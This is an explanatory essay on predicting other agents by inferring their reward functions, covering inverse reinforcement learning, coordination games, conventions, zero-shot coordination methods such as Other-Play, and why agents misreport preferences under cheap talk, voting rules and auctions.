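# Predicting other agents when their reward functions cannot be shared

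## Agents, reward functions and coordination

Inverse modelling means inferring an agent's reward, beliefs or decision rule from its observed behaviour. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Agents that act in the same place affect one another, so each usually does better if it can predict what the others will do. Knowing the others' aims would help, but they may keep those aims secret or may never have put them into words. Economists, engineers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have all developed methods for inferring aims from behaviour, under different names.

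### Two cars and one lane

A car is driving along a motorway, and a second car on the slip road has to enter the same lane. Suppose the driver already in the lane cares mostly about speed, and the driver on the slip road mostly about safety. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) describes a similar pair of self-driving cars from two companies, one of which might put speed first and the other safety.

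A *reward function* turns such concerns into numbers. It scores states and actions, and researchers model the agent as maximising the long-run total. (Economists say payoff or utility; engineers often write a cost to minimise.) Nobody has to believe that drivers do sums at the wheel, only that the sums describe their driving well enough. In traffic research the function is often a weighted sum. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, adds up efficiency, comfort and safety, with a weight for driving style that puts more emphasis on efficiency for more aggressive drivers. A cruder function will do here:

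reward = w × progress − (1 − w) × danger

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Let it be 0.8 for the speed driver and 0.2 for the safety driver. Each driver can go or yield. Going brings 5 units of progress, yielding to a car that goes brings 2, and if both yield neither gets anywhere. Danger is 5 if both go and 0 otherwise. These invented numbers give the following rewards, the speed driver's first:

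| | Safety driver goes | Safety driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed driver goes** | 3, −3 | 4, 0.4 |
| **Speed driver yields** | 1.6, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Go if the gap is longer than thirty metres" and "go nine times out of ten" are both policies. A *best response* is a policy that gives an agent the most reward, given what the others do. The speed driver's best response is to go, whatever the safety driver does (3 beats 1.6, and 4 beats 0). The safety driver's best response is to yield if the speed driver goes (0.4 beats −3) and to go if the speed driver yields (1 beats 0). So, with these numbers, only the safety driver needs to predict what the other will do.

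A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The table has exactly one, in which the speed driver goes and the safety driver yields. If both were safety drivers, either order of passing would be a Nash equilibrium, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

A real merge involves many small decisions over several seconds. The usual model for this is the *Markov game*, a sequential task in which several agents act and each has its own reward function. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) calls it a stochastic game, the name Lloyd Shapley gave it in 1953. Michael Littman's 1994 paper, which introduced these games to research on multi-agent artificial intelligence, called them Markov games. A Markov game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function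 for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a distribution over starting states. In the merge, a state lists the positions and speeds of both cars, and the actions are degrees of braking, accelerating and steering. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on how the cars got there. The table above is the special case with one state and one move.

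Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a number below 1. The two drivers' actions together determine where both cars go, so neither driver can calculate this total without assuming something about the other's policy.

### What "sharing a reward function" can mean

If a haulage firm owns both vehicles and scores each on the pair's total delay, the vehicles have a *common reward*, meaning that one function scores every agent in the group, whether or not all of them know it. Albrecht and colleagues contrast common-reward games with general-sum games, which put no restriction on how the agents' rewards relate. The change from one to the other can be small. In their foraging example, agents move about a grid collecting items. In a common-reward version, every agent receives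 +1 whenever anyone collects an item, while a general-sum version can give the +1 only to the agents that collected it.

Sharing a reward function can also mean telling another agent what it is, as when the speed driver's car transmits the weight 0.8 to the car on the slip road. A reward function shared this way is a *disclosed reward*. Disclosure does not bring the two aims closer, since the speed driver still wants to go first. The disclosure may also be false, and agents often have a reason not to disclose their reward functions or no way to do so.

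"Shared" can also mean that both agents know the function. The safety driver may have learned the weight without any message, by watching the other car for a kilometre, or may have received a message and not believed it. A *private reward* is a reward function that no agent other than its owner knows, and even the owner may not know it. Rewards are private in this sense in the setting of Caliskan and colleagues, where every agent sees the states and everyone's actions, but only its own reward.

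Coordination depends on what each agent assumes the other knows, as well as on knowing the other's reward function. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) simulates a merge between two self-driving cars. Each car had a weight between 0 and 100 on keeping a safe distance, with lower weights producing more aggressive driving. The car in the lane had a weight of 5 and the merging car had 80. When both knew the true weights, the merging car yielded and they merged safely. The cars then had to infer each other's weights, starting from estimates of 100. When each assumed that its own weight was already known to the other, their estimates were wrong and they collided. A car drives differently while it is still learning how aggressive its neighbour is, and an observer who overlooks this attributes the difference to the car's weight. When each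 car modelled the other as still learning, they merged safely, slightly later than with full knowledge.

Soltanian and Zhang chose the starting conditions of that merge to show the failure, so it can't be used to estimate how common the failure is. Their intersection test, which used 300 random pairs of weights, is better for that. There were no collisions under full knowledge, 12 (4 per cent of runs) when each car wrongly assumed the other was fully informed, and 4 when each modelled the other as a learner. When the cars also adjusted their movements to make their own weights easier to infer, the collisions disappeared, except for one in the runs that gave this signalling the least weight. This remedy still requires a good deal of sharing, because each car has to know the other's learning rule and starting estimate. A car facing a human driver would not know either.

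These meanings apply to different questions. One question is why agents with a common reward, usually one they all know, still get in each other's way. Another, about disclosure, is why people and firms do not simply announce their aims. A third is what agents can learn when rewards are private and undisclosed, so that each agent knows only its own payoffs. Researchers use inverse modelling to try to infer the rewards of one agent, or of several interacting agents, without relying on disclosure. Experiments can use any of these arrangements, because an experimenter who pays people or trains software can set the payoffs and decide who sees them. The experimenter can also give unfamiliar partners a common reward while leaving each ignorant of the other's policy. With field data, the researcher is an outsider too and has to infer rewards that nobody disclosed.

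### From reward to behaviour, and back

The *forward problem* is to work out what behaviour follows from a given reward function. Finding the Nash equilibrium in the table was a forward problem. So is reinforcement learning, in which software improves its policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. The *inverse problem* is to work out which reward function would explain observed behaviour.

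*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) also illustrates the inverse problem with a motorway merge. A self-driving car needs to join congested traffic, and there are recordings of many human drivers doing so. The inputs are trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and, in the classical version, full knowledge of how actions change the state. The output is a reward function that best explains the trajectories, here a typical driver's preferences for speed and safety. A hand-written reward function might give +1 for any action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any action that does the opposite. Arora and Doshi point out that this leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and that correcting it takes further tuning.

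The invented merge is simple enough to work backward by hand from a driver's action to the possible values of w. Suppose an observer knows the formula and all the numbers except w, and sees a driver go even though the other car was plainly going too. Going was the better choice only if 5w − 5(1 − w) exceeds 2w, so w must be above 0.625. This one observation rules out more than half of the possible weights but doesn't distinguish among the rest. Had the other car yielded, going would have been better for every driver with a weight above zero, and the observer would have learned almost nothing about w. How much an action reveals therefore depends on what the agent thought the others were doing. The inference also assumes that the driver chose the best action without error and that the observer has the right formula. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the available data could ever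 single out one reward function.

In practice, the two problems often come in sequence. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes work in which researchers first infer drivers' hidden utilities in merging games and then use them to design the automated car's policy.

### Extrapolating actions or inferring aims

An agent's *partner model* is whatever it uses to predict another agent's next actions, and it need not contain a reward function. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines an agent model broadly, as a function that takes in some of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be about its next action, its style (such as "aggressive"), or its goals and plans.

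Many of these models only extrapolate from past actions. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and treats those frequencies as the other's policy. A finer version keeps separate counts for separate situations. Poupart (2026), in a lecture on multi-agent learning, describes an algorithm of this type in which the agent keeps counts for each state, samples the others' likely actions from them, and chooses its own best response. Albrecht and Stone note that if a policy may depend on the last n observations and each can take m values, there are up to m to the power n separate distributions to store. Five observations with ten values each give up to 100,000. A situation that has never come up has no counts to base a prediction on, so the modeller must add a measure of similarity between situations to cover it.

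The alternative, which Albrecht and Stone call utility reconstruction, is to assume that the other agent maximises some unknown function, estimate that function from its actions, and predict the action that would maximise it in the current situation. On a dry road, a driver with w = 0.7 goes even when the other car is also going. If rain doubles the danger of both going, from 5 to 10, the same driver yields, because going is now worth 0.5 and yielding 1.4. A tally of dry-weather merges would wrongly predict that the driver goes, whereas a model with the right weight would predict yielding. However, an inferred reward is only reliable in a new situation if the observed actions have narrowed it down enough. The dry-weather merges show only that w exceeds 0.625, which does not settle what the driver will do in the rain, since a driver with w = 0.8 would still go.

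Inferring aims also takes more assumptions. Counting an agent's past actions does not require assuming that the agent is rational. Whether the agents' goals coincide generally does not matter for methods that predict actions, but Albrecht and Stone observe that it can matter a great deal for methods that infer intentions. For example, a driver who slows down near a merge may be making room if both drivers want the merge to go smoothly, but the same braking needs another explanation if they are competing for the gap.

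Several methods in the survey lie between these two approaches or extend them. Type-based reasoning starts from a list of complete candidate policies, such as a cautious driver and an aggressive one, and updates their probabilities after every action. It can settle on an answer after a few observations if the list includes the true type or something close to it. If not, the predictions may be wrong, and the probabilities won't show that the list is the problem. Recursive reasoning also models what the other agent thinks about the modeller, which takes much more computation. Plan recognition infers the goal and plan behind a series of actions, but most of its methods assume that the observed agent is unaware of being watched, which is doubtful when two drivers are watching each other and want the same gap.

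### One problem under several names

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference, the idea that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable shows a preference for the first. Structural estimation fits the parameters of a full decision model to such choices. John Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines is a well-known early example.

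In the engineering paper *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and recovered the criterion it optimizes in some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which performance indices make a given control law optimal, and gave a complete answer for a class of linear systems with a single control variable.

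Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later. The usual starting point is Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This is Kalman's question applied to a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with a single agent.

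Cognitive scientists study how people infer one another's goals. In 2007, Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe described this as inverse planning, in which the observer assumes that the other person plans roughly rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer their goals from their actions. In artificial intelligence, Albrecht and Stone trace opponent modelling to Brown's fictitious play and cite 1978 work by Schmidt and colleagues on plan recognition.

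| Discipline | Name | What the researcher or agent observes | What it infers | Early statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Revealed preference | Purchases, prices and budgets | A preference ordering or utility function | Samuelson, 1938 |
| Economics | Structural estimation | Choices and circumstances over time | Parameters of payoffs in a decision model | Rust, 1987 (not the first) |
| Engineering | Inverse optimal control | A control law or trajectories | The criterion that the control optimises | Bellman and Kalaba, 1963 |
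| Machine learning | Inverse reinforcement learning | States and actions in a sequential task | A reward function | Russell, 1998 |
| Cognitive science | Inverse planning | A person's or character's actions | Goals, beliefs and other mental states | Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007 |
| Artificial intelligence | Plan recognition | A series of actions | A goal and the plan for reaching it | Schmidt and colleagues, 1978 |
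| Game theory and artificial intelligence | Opponent modelling | Past play | A policy, and sometimes a utility function | Brown, 1951 |

The terms are less settled than a table suggests. Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control" for learning a map from states to actions, which need not recover any reward, whereas Kalman used it for recovering the performance index. "Opponent modelling" comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, and many researchers still use the term even when it covers partners. Working across disciplines is also becoming easier. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026), for example, cites both Rust's study of bus engines and recent machine-learning papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

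## Why agents with the same reward still need to predict each other

Two warehouse robots have the same reward, and each has the full reward function. Neither can gain by deceiving the other. They can still get in each other's way, because the reward depends on both robots' actions and each robot chooses only its own. When several joint plans are equally or almost equally good, each robot needs some idea of which plan the other is following.

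### The left-right game

Suppose the robots are carrying a long shelf and have to pass a pillar on the same side. Each chooses left or right at the same moment, without communicating. Both get 3 if both go left, which is the shorter way, and 2 if both go right. If they split, both get 0.

| | Robot B goes left | Robot B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A goes left** | 3 | 0 |
| **Robot A goes right** | 0 | 2 |

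Let p be the probability that B goes left. Going left is then worth 3p to A, and going right is worth 2(1 − p). Left is better when 3p > 2 − 2p, or p > 0.4. If p is below 0.4, A should go right, even though it knows both robots would do better if they both went left. At exactly 0.4, either action is worth 1.2.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, both robots go left. In the second, both go right, which is an equilibrium because a robot that switched alone would drop from 2 to 0. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each robot goes left with probability 0.4. Both then go left 16 per cent of the time, both go right 36 per cent of the time, and they go different ways the other 48 per cent. Their average reward is 1.2, compared with 3 if both always went left. Two robots that each tossed a fair coin would average 1.25, and 1.2 is the lowest average possible when both robots go left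 with the same probability.

Two robots that know nothing else about each other can sensibly both go left, because both can see that 3 is more than 2. This reasoning fails if both sides are worth 3, or if A has reason to think that B's software learned to go right. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives a similar example with people. Two players who are both friendly get 50 each, and two who are both aggressive get 20 each. If only one is friendly, that player gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Their rewards are not identical, but both players like the friendly outcome best. Being friendly is the better choice only if the other player is friendly with probability above two-thirds. Where everyone expects aggression, a person who tries friendliness alone gets 0 instead of 20. Some economists have suggested that theories should never predict an equilibrium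 when another is better for everyone, but Myerson objects that economists would then overlook traps of this kind.

### What a prediction is worth

The game also lets us calculate how much a prediction is worth. Suppose B's type of robot goes left a fraction q of the time, and A can consult a predictor that is right with probability a, whichever way B is about to go. Without the predictor, A's best fixed choice gives an average reward of 3q or 2(1 − q), whichever is larger. If A follows the predictor, it matches B with probability a, and its average reward is a(2 + q). The prediction is worth the second average minus the first, or zero if that is negative, because A can ignore the predictor.

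| How often B goes left | A's reward without a prediction | Accuracy above which a prediction helps | Gain at 80 per cent accuracy | Gain from a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 1.2 | 50 per cent | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 60 per cent | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70 per cent | 2.1 | 78 per cent | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 | 93 per cent | 0 | 0.2 |

A predictor that is right nine times out of ten doesn't help A if its partner goes left nine times out of ten, because A earns 2.61 on average by following the predictions and 2.7 by always going left. Predictions are most useful when the partner's probability of going left is q = 0.4, where A would expect to earn the same from either choice without them.

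Here A needs to know B's policy. A already knows B's reward function, because they share it, so inferring it from B's behaviour would add nothing. The calculation treats B's behaviour as fixed, but B may be trying to predict A too.

### "I think that you think"

Suppose the robots meet every day, and each assumes the other will repeat yesterday's move. On Monday A goes left and B goes right, and they earn nothing. On Tuesday A goes right because it expects B to go right, while B goes left because it expects A to go left. On Wednesday they swap back. Because both make the best reply to the other's last move, they never match.

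If only one robot adjusted, they would match on Tuesday. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to adjust, exactly one would adjust half the time, and they would soon match. A longer memory also solves the problem in this game. Suppose each robot counts all of the other's past moves, as in fictitious play. By Wednesday each has seen the other go left once and right once, so it estimates p at 0.5. That is above 0.4, so both go left. If both sides gave the same reward, those counts would leave each robot with a tie between left and right.

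Agents can also reason about each other before anyone moves. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines orders of this reasoning. An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the environment and does not predict its actions. An agent of order 1 predicts that its partner will act like an agent of order 0 and chooses its best response to that prediction. In general, an agent of order k assumes that its partner is of order k − 1.

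They illustrate this with two cars heading towards each other on a narrow road, whose drivers both swerve to the same side. Suppose a driver of order 0 swerves to the north verge by habit. A driver of order 1 expects that and goes south, and a driver of order 2 expects south and goes north. Two drivers of order 1 crash because both go south, and a driver of order 0 crashes into a driver of order 2 because both go north. They pass safely only when their orders differ by one, so more reasoning is not always better.

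Mu and colleagues therefore designed an agent that estimates its partner's order from how well each order has predicted the partner so far, and they tested it with language models. This helps if the partner's order doesn't change. If both agents adapt, they could keep adjusting to each other's order, just as the robots kept adjusting to each other's moves. It also helps that there are few orders to consider, since people typically go no further than order 2, according to studies that Mu and colleagues cite.

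All the orders depend on a guess about what an order-0 agent would do. If an order-1 driver thinks the order-0 driver's habit is to go north, but it is to go south, they crash as well. So the drivers need some common starting point that recursive reasoning cannot supply.

### Focal points and conventions

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often find such a starting point in the situation itself. A *focal point* is an option that stands out to each person and that each expects to stand out to the other. According to Myerson, anything in a game's surroundings or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, and therefore to play it.

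Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a few dozen people. When he asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people from that group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins, although heads and tails pay the same. In another puzzle, two people had to meet somewhere on a map that showed one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. Being the only one of its kind can therefore make an option a good meeting place. These trials were informal, but they show that people can coordinate using details that don't affect anyone's reward.

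John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory without such details. In 1988 they proposed a rule for picking one equilibrium in every game using only the payoffs. Myerson recounts that Schelling had already objected to this programme because any theorist's selection rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. A selection rule would settle the left-right game if both robots' designers followed it, but a rule of always going right would also settle it.

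A *convention* can serve the same purpose in a recurring situation. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) used Schelling's games to answer the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had asked how language could rest on conventions when people would have needed a language to agree on them. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. He defined it as a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring coordination problem, where everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do. These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

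In one of Lewis's examples, a telephone call gets cut off, and the connection comes back only if one person calls and the other waits. Neither person much minds which role they take. They have to act differently, but they can follow the same rule, such as "call back if you made the original call". Likewise, the two drivers on the narrow road can end up on opposite verges if each keeps to their own right. In many coordination problems, the agents need to find a description under which both can do "the same thing".

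The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces the idea to David Hume, who described two men rowing a boat in time with each other without having promised each other anything. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's version is arguably still the received view. The paper argues that even one person can have conventions, because past and future selves also have to coordinate. For example, a person might always leave their keys in the same bowl.

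### What the players must know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved that much less than common knowledge of the game, or of what everyone will do, is enough for Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had often assumed that such common knowledge was necessary. In the paper, to know something is to give it probability 1, and a player is rational if their action maximises expected reward given their beliefs. A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities they give to the other players' actions.

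| Number of players | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Each player is rational, knows their own reward function, and knows what the others will do | The actions form a Nash equilibrium |
| Two | Each player knows both reward functions, knows that both players are rational, and knows both conjectures | The conjectures form a Nash equilibrium |
| Three or more | Each player knows all the reward functions and knows that all are rational; the conjectures are common knowledge; the players have a common prior | All the others have the same conjecture about any given player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium |

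A common prior means that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information.

In the proof for two players, Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her rewards and her beliefs about him. Any action he thinks she might choose must therefore be a best reply to those beliefs. The same holds for every action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each player's conjecture about the other therefore contains only best replies to the other's conjecture, as in a Nash equilibrium.

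With three players, knowing each other's conjectures is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger give a counterexample in which the conjectures do not form an equilibrium, even though the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, each player knows the others' conjectures, and any two players have the same conjecture about the third.

The simplest of these results bears most directly on prediction. Players who correctly predict one another's actions need not know anyone else's reward function, or even whether the others are rational. When two players do not know each other's actions, the conditions are demanding, because each must know what the other believes as well as what the other wants. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that people can have such knowledge in ordinary business. For example, a car buyer may know which statistics the salesman has about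 how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her.

None of these conditions guarantees a good outcome. The paper's example is a version of the left-right game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one case, each player knows that the other will choose the action that leads to a reward of 1, so both rationally choose it. The left-right robots also meet the conditions for two players if each gives probability 0.4 to the other's going left and each knows this about the other. Their conjectures are then in equilibrium, but each robot expects a reward of only 1.2. The conditions also aren't necessary for equilibrium, since players can reach one by chance while knowing very little. The theorems take the players' conjectures as given and don't cover how the players formed them.

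### Other-Play and the tenth lever

Software often learns what to expect from other agents through *self-play*, in which it trains by playing with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and a program from another training run may settle on a different one. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that would work with partners the program had never met.

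"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained by self-play learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, and score 1 with their training partner. With a stranger trained the same way, they have a one in nine chance of matching, so they score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9-point lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one of its kind, like the single house on Schelling's map.

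Other-Play finds the lever that pays 0.9 by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been scrambled. Self-play maximises the expected reward J(π₁, π₂) of a pair of policies. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Because φ can swap the labels of any levers that pay 1, two agents that both always pull "lever 4" match only one time in nine. No permitted relabelling moves the lever that pays 0.9, so two agents that choose it always match.

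Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, provided the agents share no labels. Like Harsanyi and Selten, they select an equilibrium using only the structure of the game. But the designers still have to coordinate on the same method.

In 2020 Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and rely on hints about colour or number. Here the relabelling swaps the colours. Agents trained with one of the leading methods of the time averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Adding Other-Play raised the average score with agents from other runs to 15.32.

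Another change, training agents to predict whether a card was playable, had a larger effect by itself and brought the score to 17.65. Together, the two changes brought it to 22.07. In a small trial with one agent of each kind, twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and finding them can take a lot of computation. Cui, Hu and colleagues avoided this in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training agents at several levels of reasoning at the same time. The agents got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, although Hu and colleagues had tried similar ideas earlier without success.

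Removing the labels can still leave more than one answer. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice and lose a point whenever they fail to match. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-Play rates these plans equally, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches. Lever games remain a standard test. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses one in which each player sees the levers in a different random order, so that players cannot use the numbers as focal points.

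### When agents can do without explicit prediction

The robots' owner could avoid this problem by programming both to go left, or one robot could send the message "left" before they move. Because they share a reward, the sender gains nothing by lying, so the receiver can believe the message. Sending it raises each robot's expected reward by 1.8 over the mixed equilibrium. In a case like this, a reliable channel that uses few resources will usually work better than an elaborate model of the partner, provided both robots interpret the message the same way.

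An established convention also removes most of the work of predicting other agents. A driver who keeps right expects every other driver to do the same, and does not need to infer anything about any particular driver.

Agents can even reach a convention without predicting each other. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes populations in which agents copy actions that have brought high rewards, so that actions with above-average rewards spread. In a large population of robots playing the left-right game, going left spreads if more than 40 per cent of them go left at the start, and going right spreads if fewer do. But the population can settle on going right and stay there, with each robot getting a reward of 2 instead of 3, and the robots get little reward while they are still divided. This process also takes many encounters, so it doesn't help two strangers who meet at a pillar only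 once.

Agents can also coordinate well while interpreting the same signal differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated agents that invented their own signals. A sender saw the state of the environment and sent a signal, and a receiver chose an action. Both got the same reward, but neither knew the reward function and the sender never saw the action. The agents always learned to get the best possible reward, but in some pairs the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action from the one the receiver took. The agents could not detect this from their rewards. When a new partner joined, agents with mismatched interpretations could not coordinate successfully with it, even after thousands of further rounds. The mismatch did not arise in populations of at least three agents where every agent could interact with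 every other from the start.

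## Why reward functions often cannot be shared

The two warehouse robots could believe each other's messages because they had the same reward, but drivers at a merge usually don't have the same reward. When two safety drivers meet in the merging game, each has a weight of 0.2 on progress. Each gets 1 for going while the other yields, but only 0.4 for yielding while the other goes. If one can convince the other that it is a speed driver, with a weight of 0.8, the other will expect it to go and will yield. Every safety driver therefore has an incentive to make this claim, so a sensible listener ignores it.

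Agents may also want to keep their reward functions secret, or may not have one to share. Even when an agent shares its reward function honestly, the recipient may be unable to use it because it describes the world in different terms or measures reward on a different scale. Some of these obstacles have good remedies, and differences in scale matter much less for predicting an agent than for deciding what a group should do.

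### Agents may gain by misreporting

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender with private information and a receiver whose action affects both of them.

Suppose a branch manager needs a share ω of a company fund, where ω is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Head office wants to allocate ω, but the manager wants ω + b. If the allocation is a, head office's reward is −(a − ω)² and the manager's is −(a − ω − b)². Both know b, but only the manager knows ω. If she reported ω truthfully, head office would know her whole reward function.

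Let b be 0.12. If head office believed every number it heard, the manager would add 0.12 to her true need. Head office would learn to subtract 0.12, and she would then add more. In equilibrium she can send only a coarse message. In the most informative equilibrium, she says "low" if she needs less than 0.26 and "high" if she needs more. Head office allocates the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A manager who needs exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, halfway between the two allocations, so she doesn't mind which she gets. She prefers 0.13 if she needs less and 0.63 if she needs more, so she has no reason to send the wrong message.

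Each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so fewer ranges fit between 0 and 1 as b grows. From b = 0.25 upwards only one range fits, and the manager's messages carry no information. When b is 0, she can disclose her need exactly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same pattern in the communication channels that software agents develop in training, which work well when the agents have a common payoff and degrade as their rewards diverge.

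Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the sender's role in this game to eight language models and measured how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The results below exclude one model that often broke the required message format.

| Bias b | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
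|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained them nothing. But if the bias is 0.12, a sender who expects the receiver to subtract it would do better to add 0.24, so two agents that each respond well to the other would not keep communicating this honestly. The models could also be more strategic. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. People in the laboratory studies that the paper cites also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Real disclosures may therefore be more informative than the equilibrium suggests,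 though a receiver who counts on this is depending on the sender's habits.

Repeated dealings help, because a receiver can stop trusting a sender who lies. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines what happens if the two can later agree to drop a punishment that hurts them both. The receiver's best achievable payoff then falls as the bias grows, but it stays above the payoff from having no information, however large the bias. Verification also helps. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An auditor can check a company's accounts much more easily than how much a driver dislikes waiting.

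### Voting rules, payments and the piano

A group could also adopt a rule that picks an outcome based on everyone's stated preferences. Suppose nine neighbours vote on the colour of a shared door, and the colour with the most votes wins. Four like blue best, three like green best, and two like red best but prefer green to blue. If all nine vote honestly, blue wins with four votes. If the two red supporters vote for green instead, green wins with five, and they get a colour they prefer to blue.

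Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Their theorem covers every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance, as long as at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, either one voter always decides the outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls any such misreport a manipulation, without implying that the voter has done anything wrong.

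The theorem does not apply if the possible preferences are limited enough. Suppose three colleagues want their office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their ideal. If each reports an ideal temperature and they set the thermostat to the middle one, none of them can gain by lying. The colleague who wants 23 could report 30, but the middle report would still be 20.

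Payments are a more widely useful remedy. Suppose going first at a junction is worth 5 euros to one car and 3 euros to another. Each car reports a value to the road operator, and the car with the higher report goes first and pays the operator the other car's report. If both report honestly, the first car pays 3 euros and gains 2. The second could go first only by reporting more than 5, and would then pay 5 for something worth 3. A car's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins, so reporting honestly is always a best choice. This is William Vickrey's second-price auction of 1961. Nobody needs to know the cars' true values, but someone has to collect the money, and the cars have to value money.

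Payments can't prevent every loss caused by private information. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), which explains that year's economics prize, gives the example of Erika, who might sell her piano to Peter. Each values it between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's value. They name prices at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Erika gains by asking for a little more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter gains by offering a little less than it is worth to him. In the best equilibrium, they trade only if the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to him than to her. If all values are equally likely, they trade 28 per cent of the time, although a trade would benefit both 50 per cent of the time. The missed trades are the least valuable, so the pair still achieve 84 per cent of the possible gains.

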